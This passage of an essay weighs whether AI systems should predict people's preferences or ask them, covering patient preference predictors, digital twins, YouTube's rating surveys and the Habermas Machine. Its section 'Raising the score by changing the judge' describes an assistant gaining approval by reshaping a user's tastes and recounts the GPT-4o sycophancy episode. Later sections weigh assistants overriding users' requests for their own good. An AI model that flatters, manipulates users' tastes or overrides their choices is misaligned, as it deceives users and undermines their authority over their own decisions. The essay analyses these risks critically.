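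Neither proposal has reached patients. *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that 18 years after researchers first suggested the idea, no clinic had adopted one. In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, said they hadn't yet completed and formally tested a detailed P4 prototype. There have been some smaller tests:

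- *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Three models, using demographic, clinical or more personal data, all beat the participants' partners. The best accuracy was 70.6%.
- *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* asked GPT-4 to predict the choices of 50 synthetic patients, which the researchers had generated from real answers by people with a history of cancer. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, a 2025 poster on a similar test, gives an accuracy of about 70% for choices between two treatments.
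- Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people train an AI agent to act as their proxy for decisions about future care. They found 86.7% agreement with the agent.

The Swiss result is the most informative because it compares predictions with real people's answers and with their partners' guesses. But 70.6% would be unimpressive if 70% of participants gave the same answer, and much more impressive if they were evenly split. The 86.7% comes from very few people, and testing whether they agree with a proxy is easier on the proxy than testing whether it can reproduce an answer they had already given.

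### Whether a more accurate prediction shows more respect

Suppose somebody builds a predictor that clearly beats relatives. The argument for using it would need four premises:

1. Doctors respect an incapacitated patient by giving her the treatment she would have chosen.
2. There is a fact about what she would have chosen.
3. The method most likely to find that fact respects her most.
4. The predictor is more likely to find it than her relatives are.

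Some people reject the aim of choosing what the patient would have chosen. Torke, Alexander and Lantos (2008) argue in *Substituted Judgment* that the empirical evidence undermines the moral basis of this standard. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, five of whom said they wouldn't use a predictor because they had decided according to the patient's best interests, whatever the patient would have said. Patients seem to care a lot about accuracy. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what they want. But a system that overruled the family would fail to respect what those patients wanted, even if it predicted their choice of treatment perfectly.

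The second premise is harder to settle. If S once told a friend that she would never want a feeding tube, there is a definite view to discover. But if she never thought about it, her answer might have depended on who asked, how they worded the question and whether she had just visited a sick relative. A 60% probability that she would refuse could mean that she had a firm view and the predictor is 60% sure it was to refuse, or that she had no firm view and a 60% chance of refusing on any given day. In the second case, even a perfect predictor would give 60%, and somebody else would have to decide what to do.

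Earp and colleagues concede that nobody can know for sure what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. She may have left no record, she may die, and even if she recovers, her illness may have changed her. They reply that every method, including relying on relatives, faces this problem, and that researchers should compare the available methods. Researchers could study people shortly before they lose capacity and compare predictions with what they say then.

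This is a good answer to a doctor who demands certainty, but it doesn't show that there is always a preference to predict. When there is none, it makes little sense to compare how accurate predictors and relatives are, and who S would have trusted to decide may matter more.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about the third premise. Some critics hold that a decision respects a patient only if it rests on the reasons she herself would have considered. The original predictor fails this test, because S wouldn't refuse a feeding tube on the ground that other women her age refuse one. Others object that a machine can't appreciate her reasons, even if it has processed all her emails.

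Earp and colleagues think the objection about appreciating reasons would hold machines to a higher standard than relatives. If a husband correctly states, from a recent conversation, what his wife would want, we normally think he has done enough, even if he doesn't understand why she wanted it. That seems right, but he is passing on what she said, so he needs only to have understood it. A predictor that infers an answer from her shopping history isn't in the same position, because she never gave the answer. So the example shows that a chooser can respect someone without understanding her reasons when she has made her wishes known, but not that an accurate inference would do as well.

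Unlike Groll's patient Bob, S can't refuse a feeding tube now, so someone has to estimate her judgement. But she could have decided some things earlier, such as which treatments to refuse, which relative to trust, or whether to let anyone use a predictor.

Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2007 that people could state in an advance directive whether they would want a surrogate or a predictor to decide. Earp and colleagues recommend making the P4 voluntary wherever possible and letting people exclude data sources such as old social media posts. If S had chosen the P4, its prediction would still have been an estimate, but her own report would have determined who or what made it.

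Earp and colleagues also describe a proposal by other ethicists to use the P4 while the patient is still well, to draft an advance directive that she could correct and approve. The prediction would only be a suggestion, and she would decide what the directive said. Funer and Hempeler call for more investment in digital tools that help people plan ahead in this way. This seems the most promising use of the P4, though it doesn't help people who never complete a directive, or in situations the directive doesn't cover.

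The remaining premise is the factual one, that a predictor would be more accurate than relatives. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues, roughly, that a P4 adds little when there is good evidence about the individual and can't be trusted when there isn't. This argument probably leaves out cases in which the evidence exists but nobody can find it without help. In an example that Earp and colleagues quote, a system explains its prediction by citing a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to live like his friend's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. John's family can then read the email, which is his own report, although it is an old one, and don't have to trust the system's prediction.

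Clinicians may also give a prediction more authority than its designers intended. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* notes that courts prioritise substituted judgement over best interests, so a clinical team might feel bound by a prediction meant only to inform the discussion. Surrogates would like to prevent this. In the interviews, 21 of the 26 supported predictors, but a common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made.

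### Simulated respondents and digital twins

Researchers can test predictions more thoroughly on healthy people, who can answer hundreds of questions and then answer them again. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. A language model then read each transcript and answered survey questions as that person. The researchers have since revised the study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often different methods matched people's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

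| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| Both, with a model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

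The last row shows how consistently people answer when asked the same questions again. Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by this figure. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that the original interview-based agents reached 85% of people's own consistency. Earp and colleagues describe this as an accuracy of about 85%, which overstates how accurate the agents were.

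By the same calculation, the simulation that used both interviews and surveys reached about 92% of people's own consistency. But giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75%, without distinguishing one person from another. The simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, which is a more informative measure. That is still much better than using demographic details, which hardly helped.

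A simulation can match a person's answers more often than she repeats them herself. Suppose that on every yes-or-no question, a person gives her usual answer 88% of the time. If she is asked twice, she will agree with herself about 79% of the time, because she sometimes departs from her usual answer on only one occasion. A simulation that always gave her usual answer would match her 88% of the time. It would describe her typical opinion better than a single survey does, although it would miss any change of mind.

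Park and colleagues also checked whether the simulations captured the individual. Simulations based on demographics matched the person's answers 61% of the time, but matched those of a generic simulation, given no information about anyone, 75% of the time. Simulations based on the interview and survey answers matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64% of the time. Some of this success came from finding answers rather than predicting them, because the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten. They gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten.

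The interviews didn't help with choices about real money. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulations behaved too much like someone trying to earn as much as possible. Booking a flight also involves money, though it isn't much like these games, so Ana's assistant shouldn't assume that a good model of her opinions will predict her purchases.

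Other researchers have built *digital twins*, simulations of particular people based on many of their past answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes the 2025 data set Twin-2K-500, which has more than 500 answers from each person. The data set's standard twins predicted people's answers with an average accuracy of 71.7%, about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. The twins also reproduced about half of the behavioural effects that the researchers tested.

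*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared these twins with the people they represent in 19 new studies. It measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. This measure can give high scores to predictions that don't distinguish one person from another. If a third of people answer 3, a third 4 and a third 5, twins that all answer 4 score 0.89 on average.

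*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models predicted personality with low average error because they stayed close to what is typical of people in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. Even having the right information about a person isn't always enough. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's own decisions about who should receive a kidney, and they became little or no better at predicting that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions predicted the rest with 82% accuracy when people had to choose one of two patients.

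In all these studies, researchers check the prediction against the person's actual answer. An assistant that used a twin to avoid asking Ana would not have her answers to check against. It would need to keep asking her some questions, preferably chosen at random, to find out whether the twin was still right.

### Predicting satisfaction from a few viewers' answers

YouTube uses a large-scale version of this method. In a 2021 blog post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, wrote that the company asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. It counts the time they spent on the video as "valued" only if they give it four or five. Most people never fill in a survey for most videos, so YouTube trained a model on the survey responses to predict how everyone else would answer. The recommendation system uses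 those predictions along with clicks, viewing time and other signals.

Predicting viewers' ratings is probably better than relying on viewing time alone, but a viewer's own rating never determines what the system recommends. If Ana gives a cookery video one star, the system uses her rating only as evidence about her and viewers like her. To determine the recommendations herself, she would need something like a button that blocks a channel, and the system would have to apply the block every time.

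Goodrow said YouTube keeps some survey answers out of the training data to check the model's predictions. This test covers only people who answer surveys. Suppose half of a video's viewers liked it, and 3% of those viewers answer the survey, compared with 1% of those who didn't like it. Then three-quarters of the answers will be favourable. A model with no other information would predict 75% satisfaction, which would match the held-back answers even though the true figure is 50%. To detect the error, YouTube would need answers from people who usually ignore its surveys.

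### A simulated vote and a real one

The *Habermas Machine*, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Science* in 2024, also makes predictions about people, but then asks them what they think. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how citizens can reach agreement through discussion. The system helps a small group write a statement on a political question that its members can all accept. (A similar but earlier system is part of the evidence Earp and colleagues give that language models can infer preferences from what people write.)

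The process works like this:

1. Each member writes down an opinion, for instance on whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts a number of possible group statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the drafts that go forward.
5. The members judge the selected text and write criticisms of it.
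6. The system produces new drafts that take account of the criticisms, holds another simulated vote, and lets the members compare the revised statement with the earlier one.

Tessler and colleagues found that participants tended to prefer the system's statements to those of human mediators.

The simulated vote saves the members a lot of reading. If five members each spent a minute on each of 16 drafts, they would spend a combined 80 minutes on every round. But the rankings in step 4 are estimates, which the system counts like ballots even though no member has cast them. The system uses a member's own evaluation only when she judges a statement she has read, and even then the other members can outvote her.

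The system therefore has a limited version of the problem with Ana's list of flights. If its reward model misunderstands a member who wrote only two sentences, a draft that everyone would have liked may lose the simulated vote, and the group can't choose it because they never see it. Members can reject the statements they are shown and criticise them for leaving something out, but whether the next draft includes it depends on another prediction.

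The designers could reduce this problem by letting members look through the discarded drafts or propose their own statements. They could also occasionally ask the group to rank a few drafts before the simulated vote, then compare the real rankings with the predicted ones. Where the two often differed, the group could vote on more of the drafts itself.

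## Evaluations that are mistaken, unformed or changed by the system

A group that votes on every draft can still choose one its members come to regret, because they may have misunderstood it, had no real opinion when the vote began, or taken their opinion from the system that wrote it. Ana's report that she prefers noon has the same weaknesses. She may have misread the timetable, had no preference until the assistant asked, or come to like noon flights only because the assistant has been praising them for months. Any of these could be a reason not to treat her report as decisive.

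### What she would have chosen

Customers in a cafeteria are more likely to take food placed at eye level, although few care where it sits. People choosing a snack for next week pick a richer one if they are hungry now. Behavioural economists have collected many such cases, which make it hard to treat every choice as a person's considered view of what is good for her.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the cafeteria example famous, point out that somebody has to decide where the fruit goes. They think the director should arrange the food so that customers choose what she believes is best for them, while keeping everything on sale. According to Sugden, their later book *Nudge* says the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In effect, this means satisfying people's latent preferences, here meaning what they would choose with full attention, complete information,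 unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

Philosophers have a similar idea, the *ideal-adviser* account, on which Ana's good is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of her would want for Ana as she actually is. That may differ from what the informed Ana would want for herself. If Ana already knew everything in the Lisbon guidebook, she wouldn't want to read it, but she might still advise her actual self to read it.

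The fully informed Ana doesn't exist, so nobody can report her idealised judgement. An assistant that acts on what it supposes she would advise is using an imputed estimate. Asking the real Ana can't test this estimate. If the assistant tells her about the cancellations and asks again, it learns only what she wants when she knows one more fact.

In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo raises the deeper worry that a perfectly rational Ana might have different interests from the real one, who could be indifferent to getting what her rational self prefers. The ideal-adviser account partly avoids this by asking what the adviser wants for the real Ana. But people can rationally prefer something that makes them worse off, such as taking on a harm to spare somebody else. If Ana takes the dawn flight so that Ben can have the last noon seat, more information wouldn't change her mind, but the dawn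 flight still isn't better for her.

Fanciullo therefore separates two senses of "prefer". Jill would love a glass of wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband to stay sober. She has a *genuine* preference for the wine, meaning that it attracts her, and a *behavioural* preference for the water, meaning that she is disposed to choose it all things considered. An assistant that sees only her order can't tell which kind of preference it reflects, and could wrongly conclude that she likes water better.

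### Whether there is a rational agent inside

Sugden and two colleagues argue that the search for latent preferences assumes an *inner rational agent*, a consistent chooser inside each person whose decisions psychology distorts before the person acts. They see no reason to believe in this agent. If attention already explains why people take the food at eye level, we don't need to assume a second mental process that produces perfectly consistent preferences but plays no part in the choice.

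He also complains that economists who use latent preferences seldom define error precisely. If Ana chooses differently depending on which flight the app lists first, a designer looking for her latent preference has to call one of her choices a mistake, although attention explains both equally well.

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees with much of this but thinks economists can still measure people's welfare in a way that defers to their own views. She begins with a dilemma about latent preferences. If they are states people are actually in, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe. If latent preferences are only what people would prefer in ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what people care about now.

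Thoma avoids this problem by starting from people's desires about the features of their options. Ana wants sleep, a low fare and an afternoon in Lisbon. She doesn't already have a ranking of flights, but forms one from these desires when she has to choose. If she does this badly, her choice is a mistake by her own standards, and we can say so without assuming an inner rational agent.

To apply this, Thoma defends a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It has two steps:

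1. Discard the choices that are clearly mistakes. In Bernheim's later version, the person must have misunderstood her options in a way that conflicts with the information available to her, and would otherwise have chosen differently.
2. Count one option as better for her than another only if, in the remaining choices, she never picks the second when the first is available.

Suppose the app offers Ana the same three flights on three occasions, in a different order each time.

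| Listed first | Ana's choice | Evidence of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 a.m. | 5 a.m. | None |
| Noon | Noon | None |
| 11 p.m., shown as "11:00" | 11 p.m. | She thought it left in the morning, and would have taken the noon flight |

Once we discard the third choice, the 5 a.m. and noon flights both rank above the 11 p.m. one, which Ana never picks when she understands the list. The method doesn't rank the first two against each other, so an assistant that followed it would have no grounds for saying Ana was wrong to take either.

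Thoma thinks this gap in the ranking is appropriate. Ana's desires for sleep and a low fare may be too vague to settle how much sleep a given saving is worth. A perfectly rational Ana might toss a coin and stick to the result so that nobody could exploit her inconsistency, but the result would not be evidence of what is good for the real Ana.

The method depends heavily on the first step. If we had kept the third choice, it would have ranked none of the flights. Thoma therefore sets a high burden of proof for calling a choice a mistake, and notes that the evidence is hard to get "short of talking to the agent". An economist with a million shopping records can't talk to the shoppers, but Ana's assistant can tell her that the flight leaves at 11 at night and ask whether she still wants it. The assistant can then act on her new answer instead of estimating what she would have said with better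 information.

Thoma admits that her account permits *means paternalism*, which is helping people reach their own ends when they are likely to choose the wrong means. She asks why someone who defers to people's mistaken views about what is ultimately good for them shouldn't also defer to their mistaken views about means. Her argument doesn't settle that question. But because it is about how to measure welfare, it can support the conclusion that Ana picked the wrong flight without supporting an assistant that quietly books another.

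### Wants that don't exist yet

Warning Ana about the departure time helps only if she has wants that the warning can serve. In *What Should Economists Do?*, an address published in 1964, Buchanan argued that people often don't know what they want. The Fraser Institute's *What Should Economists Do—and Not Do?* illustrates his reasoning with a choice between a peach and a pear. If you are certain that you'd enjoy the peach more, the choice is mechanical, and a computer could make it for you. But if you don't know what you want, Buchanan wrote, "no possible computer can derive my utility function", because the function doesn't exist.

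This goes further than his argument in *Cost and Choice*, where the person choosing has an evaluation that nobody else can observe. Here, there may be no evaluation to observe, so the oracle he later imagined, which reveals everybody's preferences, would have nothing to reveal. In a later passage quoted on the blog Cafe Hayek (2011), he called it a "more radical notion" that even individuals lack well-defined objectives apart from their choices. His 1979 essay *Natural and Artifactual Man* adds that people choose partly to become someone different, for instance by studying music until they enjoy pieces that used to bore them.

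Buchanan's contrast between knowing what you want and having no utility function leaves out most ordinary cases. Ana may be sure that she likes sleep and low fares without knowing how to trade one against the other. A computer could still rule out a flight that leaves earlier, costs more and is otherwise no better. It would fail only on choices that require a trade-off she hasn't made.

People can also be predictable and still object when someone else chooses for them. Sugden says that over five years he chose between coffee and Coke hundreds of times, and almost certainly took coffee every time. A computer could easily forecast his next drink, but he still wants Coke on the menu in case he ever fancies one. He also thinks Buchanan was wrong to rest the value of liberty on unpredictability and self-creation, because a planner could then conclude that people with settled habits don't need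 liberty.

Conversely, an assistant can perfectly predict a choice that has no settled preference behind it. If Ana always takes whichever flight is listed first, the assistant can predict her choice only because it ordered the list.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, bring together research suggesting that people often construct their preferences while answering. Their examples include several kinds of experiment:

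- People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the probabilities are the same.
- The order and wording of survey questions change the answers.
- People express different preferences depending on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.
- After making a choice, people often value the option they picked more and the one they rejected less, mainly when their initial preference was weak.

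The third finding is awkward for anyone who wants a procedure to reveal what people already think. A bet with a 90% chance of $10 and a bet with a 10% chance of $90 are both worth $9 on average. In the classic pattern, a person picks the safer bet when she has to choose, but names a higher price for the riskier one. She would therefore get the safer bet if she chose from a menu, but her bids in an auction would suggest that she values the riskier one more, and neither answer is obviously the mistake.

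The last finding affects how an assistant learns. Suppose Ana hardly cares when she flies, and the assistant suggests noon based on a weak guess. She accepts, and then likes noon flights a little more. On the next trip she asks for one, and the assistant treats this as confirmation of its guess, although its suggestion helped create the preference.

These experiments don't show that people have no settled wants. Sugden's taste for coffee and Ana's dread of being stranded at an airport would probably stay the same whatever the wording. The effects seem greatest when a choice is unfamiliar or the options are good in different ways.

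In those cases, the difference between a report that decides and a report that serves as evidence matters especially. When Ana has no preference yet, her answer can't be good evidence of one, and a choice model that treats it as a noisy reading of her true score will be estimating a score that doesn't exist. Her answer can still decide, because a person who makes up her mind at the ticket counter has made a decision like any other, and it is hers as long as nobody steered her towards it. Even then, somebody has to choose the wording and the order of the list, and neither choice is neutral.

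### Aiming at something other than preferences

If preferences are often makeshift, perhaps an AI system should aim at the values people make them from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each of her values, such as comfort or thrift, then tries to weigh these evaluations against each other, and finally acts on the result. The second stage can fail, as when someone has to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a materially secure one with no political freedom. She may think that neither option is better, but also that they are not equally good.

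If Ana considered the dawn and noon flights exactly equal, taking $5 off the dawn fare would settle the matter, so if she is still torn after the discount, she didn't consider them equal. A reward model that gives each option a single number can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention ranges as an alternative. Suppose the dawn flight scores between 4 and 8, the noon flight between 5 and 7, and the 11 p.m. flight between 1 and 3. The assistant could then drop the 11 p.m. flight and let Ana choose between the other two, whose ranges overlap.

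They propose that a general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant rather than to satisfy its user's preferences. They say a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and doesn't pretend to know which is best. They think RLHF already works a little like this, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether they would like to receive it themselves.

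For hard choices, this ideal gives the same result as a rule that lets Ana decide. The result is less clear for easy choices, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. Suppose Ana has always been thrifty and suddenly asks for the $600 seat. This may be a lapse or a deliberate treat, and an assistant that protects her thrift has to guess which. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want society to agree on the standards for assistants, but somebody would still have to decide how those standards apply to Ana's request.

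Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, explain why idealising preferences doesn't avoid such judgements. Anyone who tries to separate a person's values from her impulses and addictions has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions distort a choice. Preferences alone can't settle these questions, so the answers have to come from an outside view of what is good for people.

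They recommend *thick models of value*, which record what a person cares about and how her reasons fit together. One method they describe is to interview people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Interviewees say what they would consider in choosing their words, such as whether a reply is kind or supportive, whereas a vote would collect positions for and against abortion and a free-text survey would collect slogans. In Ana's case, "wants to arrive rested enough to work" would be more useful than "prefers noon", because it also applies to trains.

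A thick model still requires a theory of what counts as a value. Some of the theories that Edelman and colleagues discuss exclude anything people want only as a means, such as wealth. Someone who cares about being rich for its own sake might think the resulting model misdescribes her. The assistant would also have to estimate how each value applies to the flights on offer. Its estimate would be richer than one based on a list of past bookings, but it would still be imputed. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is mostly theoretical so far.

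They also criticise AI companies for writing values down as plain text, and count both Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave) as examples. In one of their cases, a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A system instructed to "be helpful to users" could decide to give her the answers so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the concepts as a compromise, and all three would be consistent with the instruction.

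An instruction to respect users' choices and also care about their wellbeing doesn't settle what a system should do when the two conflict. If Ana, who is still recovering from pneumonia, asks for the 5 a.m. flight, the system has to decide which half of the instruction to follow. A company could settle this in advance with a rule. "Mention the risk once, then book what she asks for" leaves the decision to Ana, while "act in the user's long-term interest" lets the system overrule her based on its own estimate. Either rule could appear in a document that promises to put users first, so a reader comparing such documents should check whether the user or the system decides when wishes and wellbeing conflict.

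### Raising the score by changing the judge

So far, the assistant has had to work with Ana's evaluations as they are. But if developers train it on her approval, it can raise its score either by booking flights that suit her better or by changing what she approves of.

Suppose Ana's taste in departure times varies from trip to trip, and the assistant guesses it correctly 60% of the time. Over 20 trips, she approves of 12 bookings. Now suppose the assistant always books noon flights instead, and tells her each time that they are sensible. At first she approves of only half of these bookings. After five trips she has come to agree, and she approves of 90% of the rest.

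| Strategy | Bookings she approves at the time | Bookings that suit her original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Follow her varied tastes | 12 | 12 |
| Always book noon and praise it | 16 | 10 |

The second strategy gets a third more approval but serves her original tastes less well. If developers reward total approval over 20 trips, training makes the behaviour that produced it more likely, even if the assistant doesn't want this result or know that it is changing her. If they reward only the next rating, the incentive is weaker, because always booking noon does slightly worse over the first five trips. Even then, training could favour flattering descriptions of each flight, which get immediate approval.

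An update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, showed the second, short-term kind of failure. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

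OpenAI traced the problem partly to its use of users' ratings. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

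An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Late one night, Ana writes that she will resign because her boss keeps booking her on dawn flights. An honest reply suggesting she sleep on it scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply calling her brave scores 6 and 9.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs-up | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
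|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training favours the honest reply as long as the primary signal has more than two-thirds of the weight. Below that, it favours the flattering one, although nobody has told the system to flatter.

The buttons gave OpenAI some useful information. The company said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people press these buttons straight after reading a reply, before they have experienced its consequences. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time. Futurism reports that the company released the update despite reports from expert testers about the model's behaviour.

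This is a company's early diagnosis of its own product, not a controlled experiment, and several things changed at once. It is reasonable evidence that training on quick approval can produce flattery, but it doesn't show that the flattery changed anyone's lasting preferences, which would be harder to establish.

A company could ask people to rate the same advice again a month later. This would help with Ana's resignation letter, since by then she would know whether she regretted sending it. It would help less with the noon flights, because she would be judging them with her changed tastes. To detect such changes, the company could give a randomly chosen group of users neutral descriptions of flights and see whether their tastes came to differ from everyone else's. If they did, the company would know that its descriptions were influencing people, but not which group was better off.

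### Which changes count as improvements

Changing someone's tastes doesn't always harm them. A piano teacher, for example, changes what her pupils enjoy, and they pay her for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that when someone's preferences change because they learn a fact, an assistant can aim to satisfy the better-informed preferences. But when preferences change through drift, habit or adapting to bad circumstances, the new ones aren't more rational than the old.

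An assistant that scores each booking by Ana's tastes at the time will choose the strategy that changes her tastes, by 16 to 12. If it scores every booking by her original tastes, it will avoid that strategy but have no reason to help her acquire new tastes. Averaging over the whole period requires weighting her earlier and later tastes, and nobody has an obvious right to set those weights.

Kanwal and Tran would govern the change itself. They want people's values to develop in ways that people endorse on reflection and that rest on sound information, with limits on manipulation. But influence can produce this endorsement. After hearing noon flights praised over 20 trips, Ana would probably say she was glad to have discovered them.

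It is safer to ask people before trying to change them. If Ana tells the assistant that she'd like to become a morning person, and it then starts suggesting earlier flights, she has authorised the attempt to change her. She hasn't if it suggests them unasked because dawn flights are easier to book. She can't know in advance what being a morning person will be like, but a child at a first piano lesson and Buchanan's student of music can't know what their own changes will be like either.

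### When somebody else should have the last word

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against overriding people for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), he held that society may try to persuade a competent adult to act for his own good, but may use force against him only to prevent harm to others. Mill thought that an ordinary person usually knows his own circumstances far better than anyone else can. He also thought that a person's own way of arranging his life is best partly because it is his own, which is a reason to defer to him even when someone else would choose more accurately.

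Mill allowed an exception that closely resembles means paternalism. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. For Ana, a misread departure time usually calls for a warning. But if the assistant discovers the error a minute before the fare closes, while she is asleep, its situation is closer to that of the bystander who has no time to warn the man.

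The case for going further is that some mistakes are terrible and permanent, and some people can't use a warning. Kanwal and Tran point to smoking and substance use, where public health bodies treat addiction and misinformation as good reasons to try to change what people want. Medical ethics likewise distinguishes a competent refusal from one that comes from coercion or illness. Respecting Ana's choices doesn't require an assistant to help her send her savings to a fraudster who has convinced her he is her bank.

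Such cases are hard to identify without including many others. Suppose 1,000 people ask for flights that look odd, and 50 of them are making a mistake. An assistant that spots 90% of mistakes and wrongly flags 10% of sound requests will flag 45 mistakes and 95 sound requests. If it overrides every request it flags, it frustrates about two people for each one it helps. If it instead asks "This leaves at 11 at night. Is that right?", it can catch the same 45 mistakes and take only a few seconds of the other 95 people's time.

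Asking also shows the designers how accurate their detector is. If 95 of the 140 people keep their booking after the warning, the designers learn that most of its alarms were false. If the assistant rebooks all 140 without asking, nobody finds out how the original flights would have gone. Some people will complain, but a system that classifies them as mistaken can discount their complaints as part of the mistake. Approval from the rest is weak evidence, because people tend to grow fonder of what they end up with. This makes the estimate behind an override hard to check, and when millions of people use the same system, the same error can affect all of them.

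Mill permits persuasion, but an assistant needs to use it more carefully than a neighbour, who is only one of many people Ana hears from. If an assistant talks to her every day and its developers train it on her approval, its warnings could become another way of changing what she approves of. It can reduce that risk by telling her the relevant fact once and then doing as she says.

A warning won't help someone who already knows the facts and can't stop. A viewer still watching videos at 2 a.m. will probably press "continue" if the app asks her, and regret it in the morning. The app could impose a bedtime based on its estimate of what she really wants, or she could set one herself in the afternoon. Buchanan approved of people binding their future selves in this way, even by authorising somebody else to enforce the limit. Sugden warns that once planners think of people as having a sensible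 self and an impulsive one, they start to suppose that everyone secretly wants restrictions.

The app can respect both points by enforcing only the limits that people set. It also needs a rule for changing them, because a bedtime that the viewer can cancel at 2 a.m. does nothing, and one she can never cancel holds her to what she wanted one afternoon. If changes took effect the next day, she could revise the limit while she is rested, and the app wouldn't have to judge which of her conflicting preferences is the real one.
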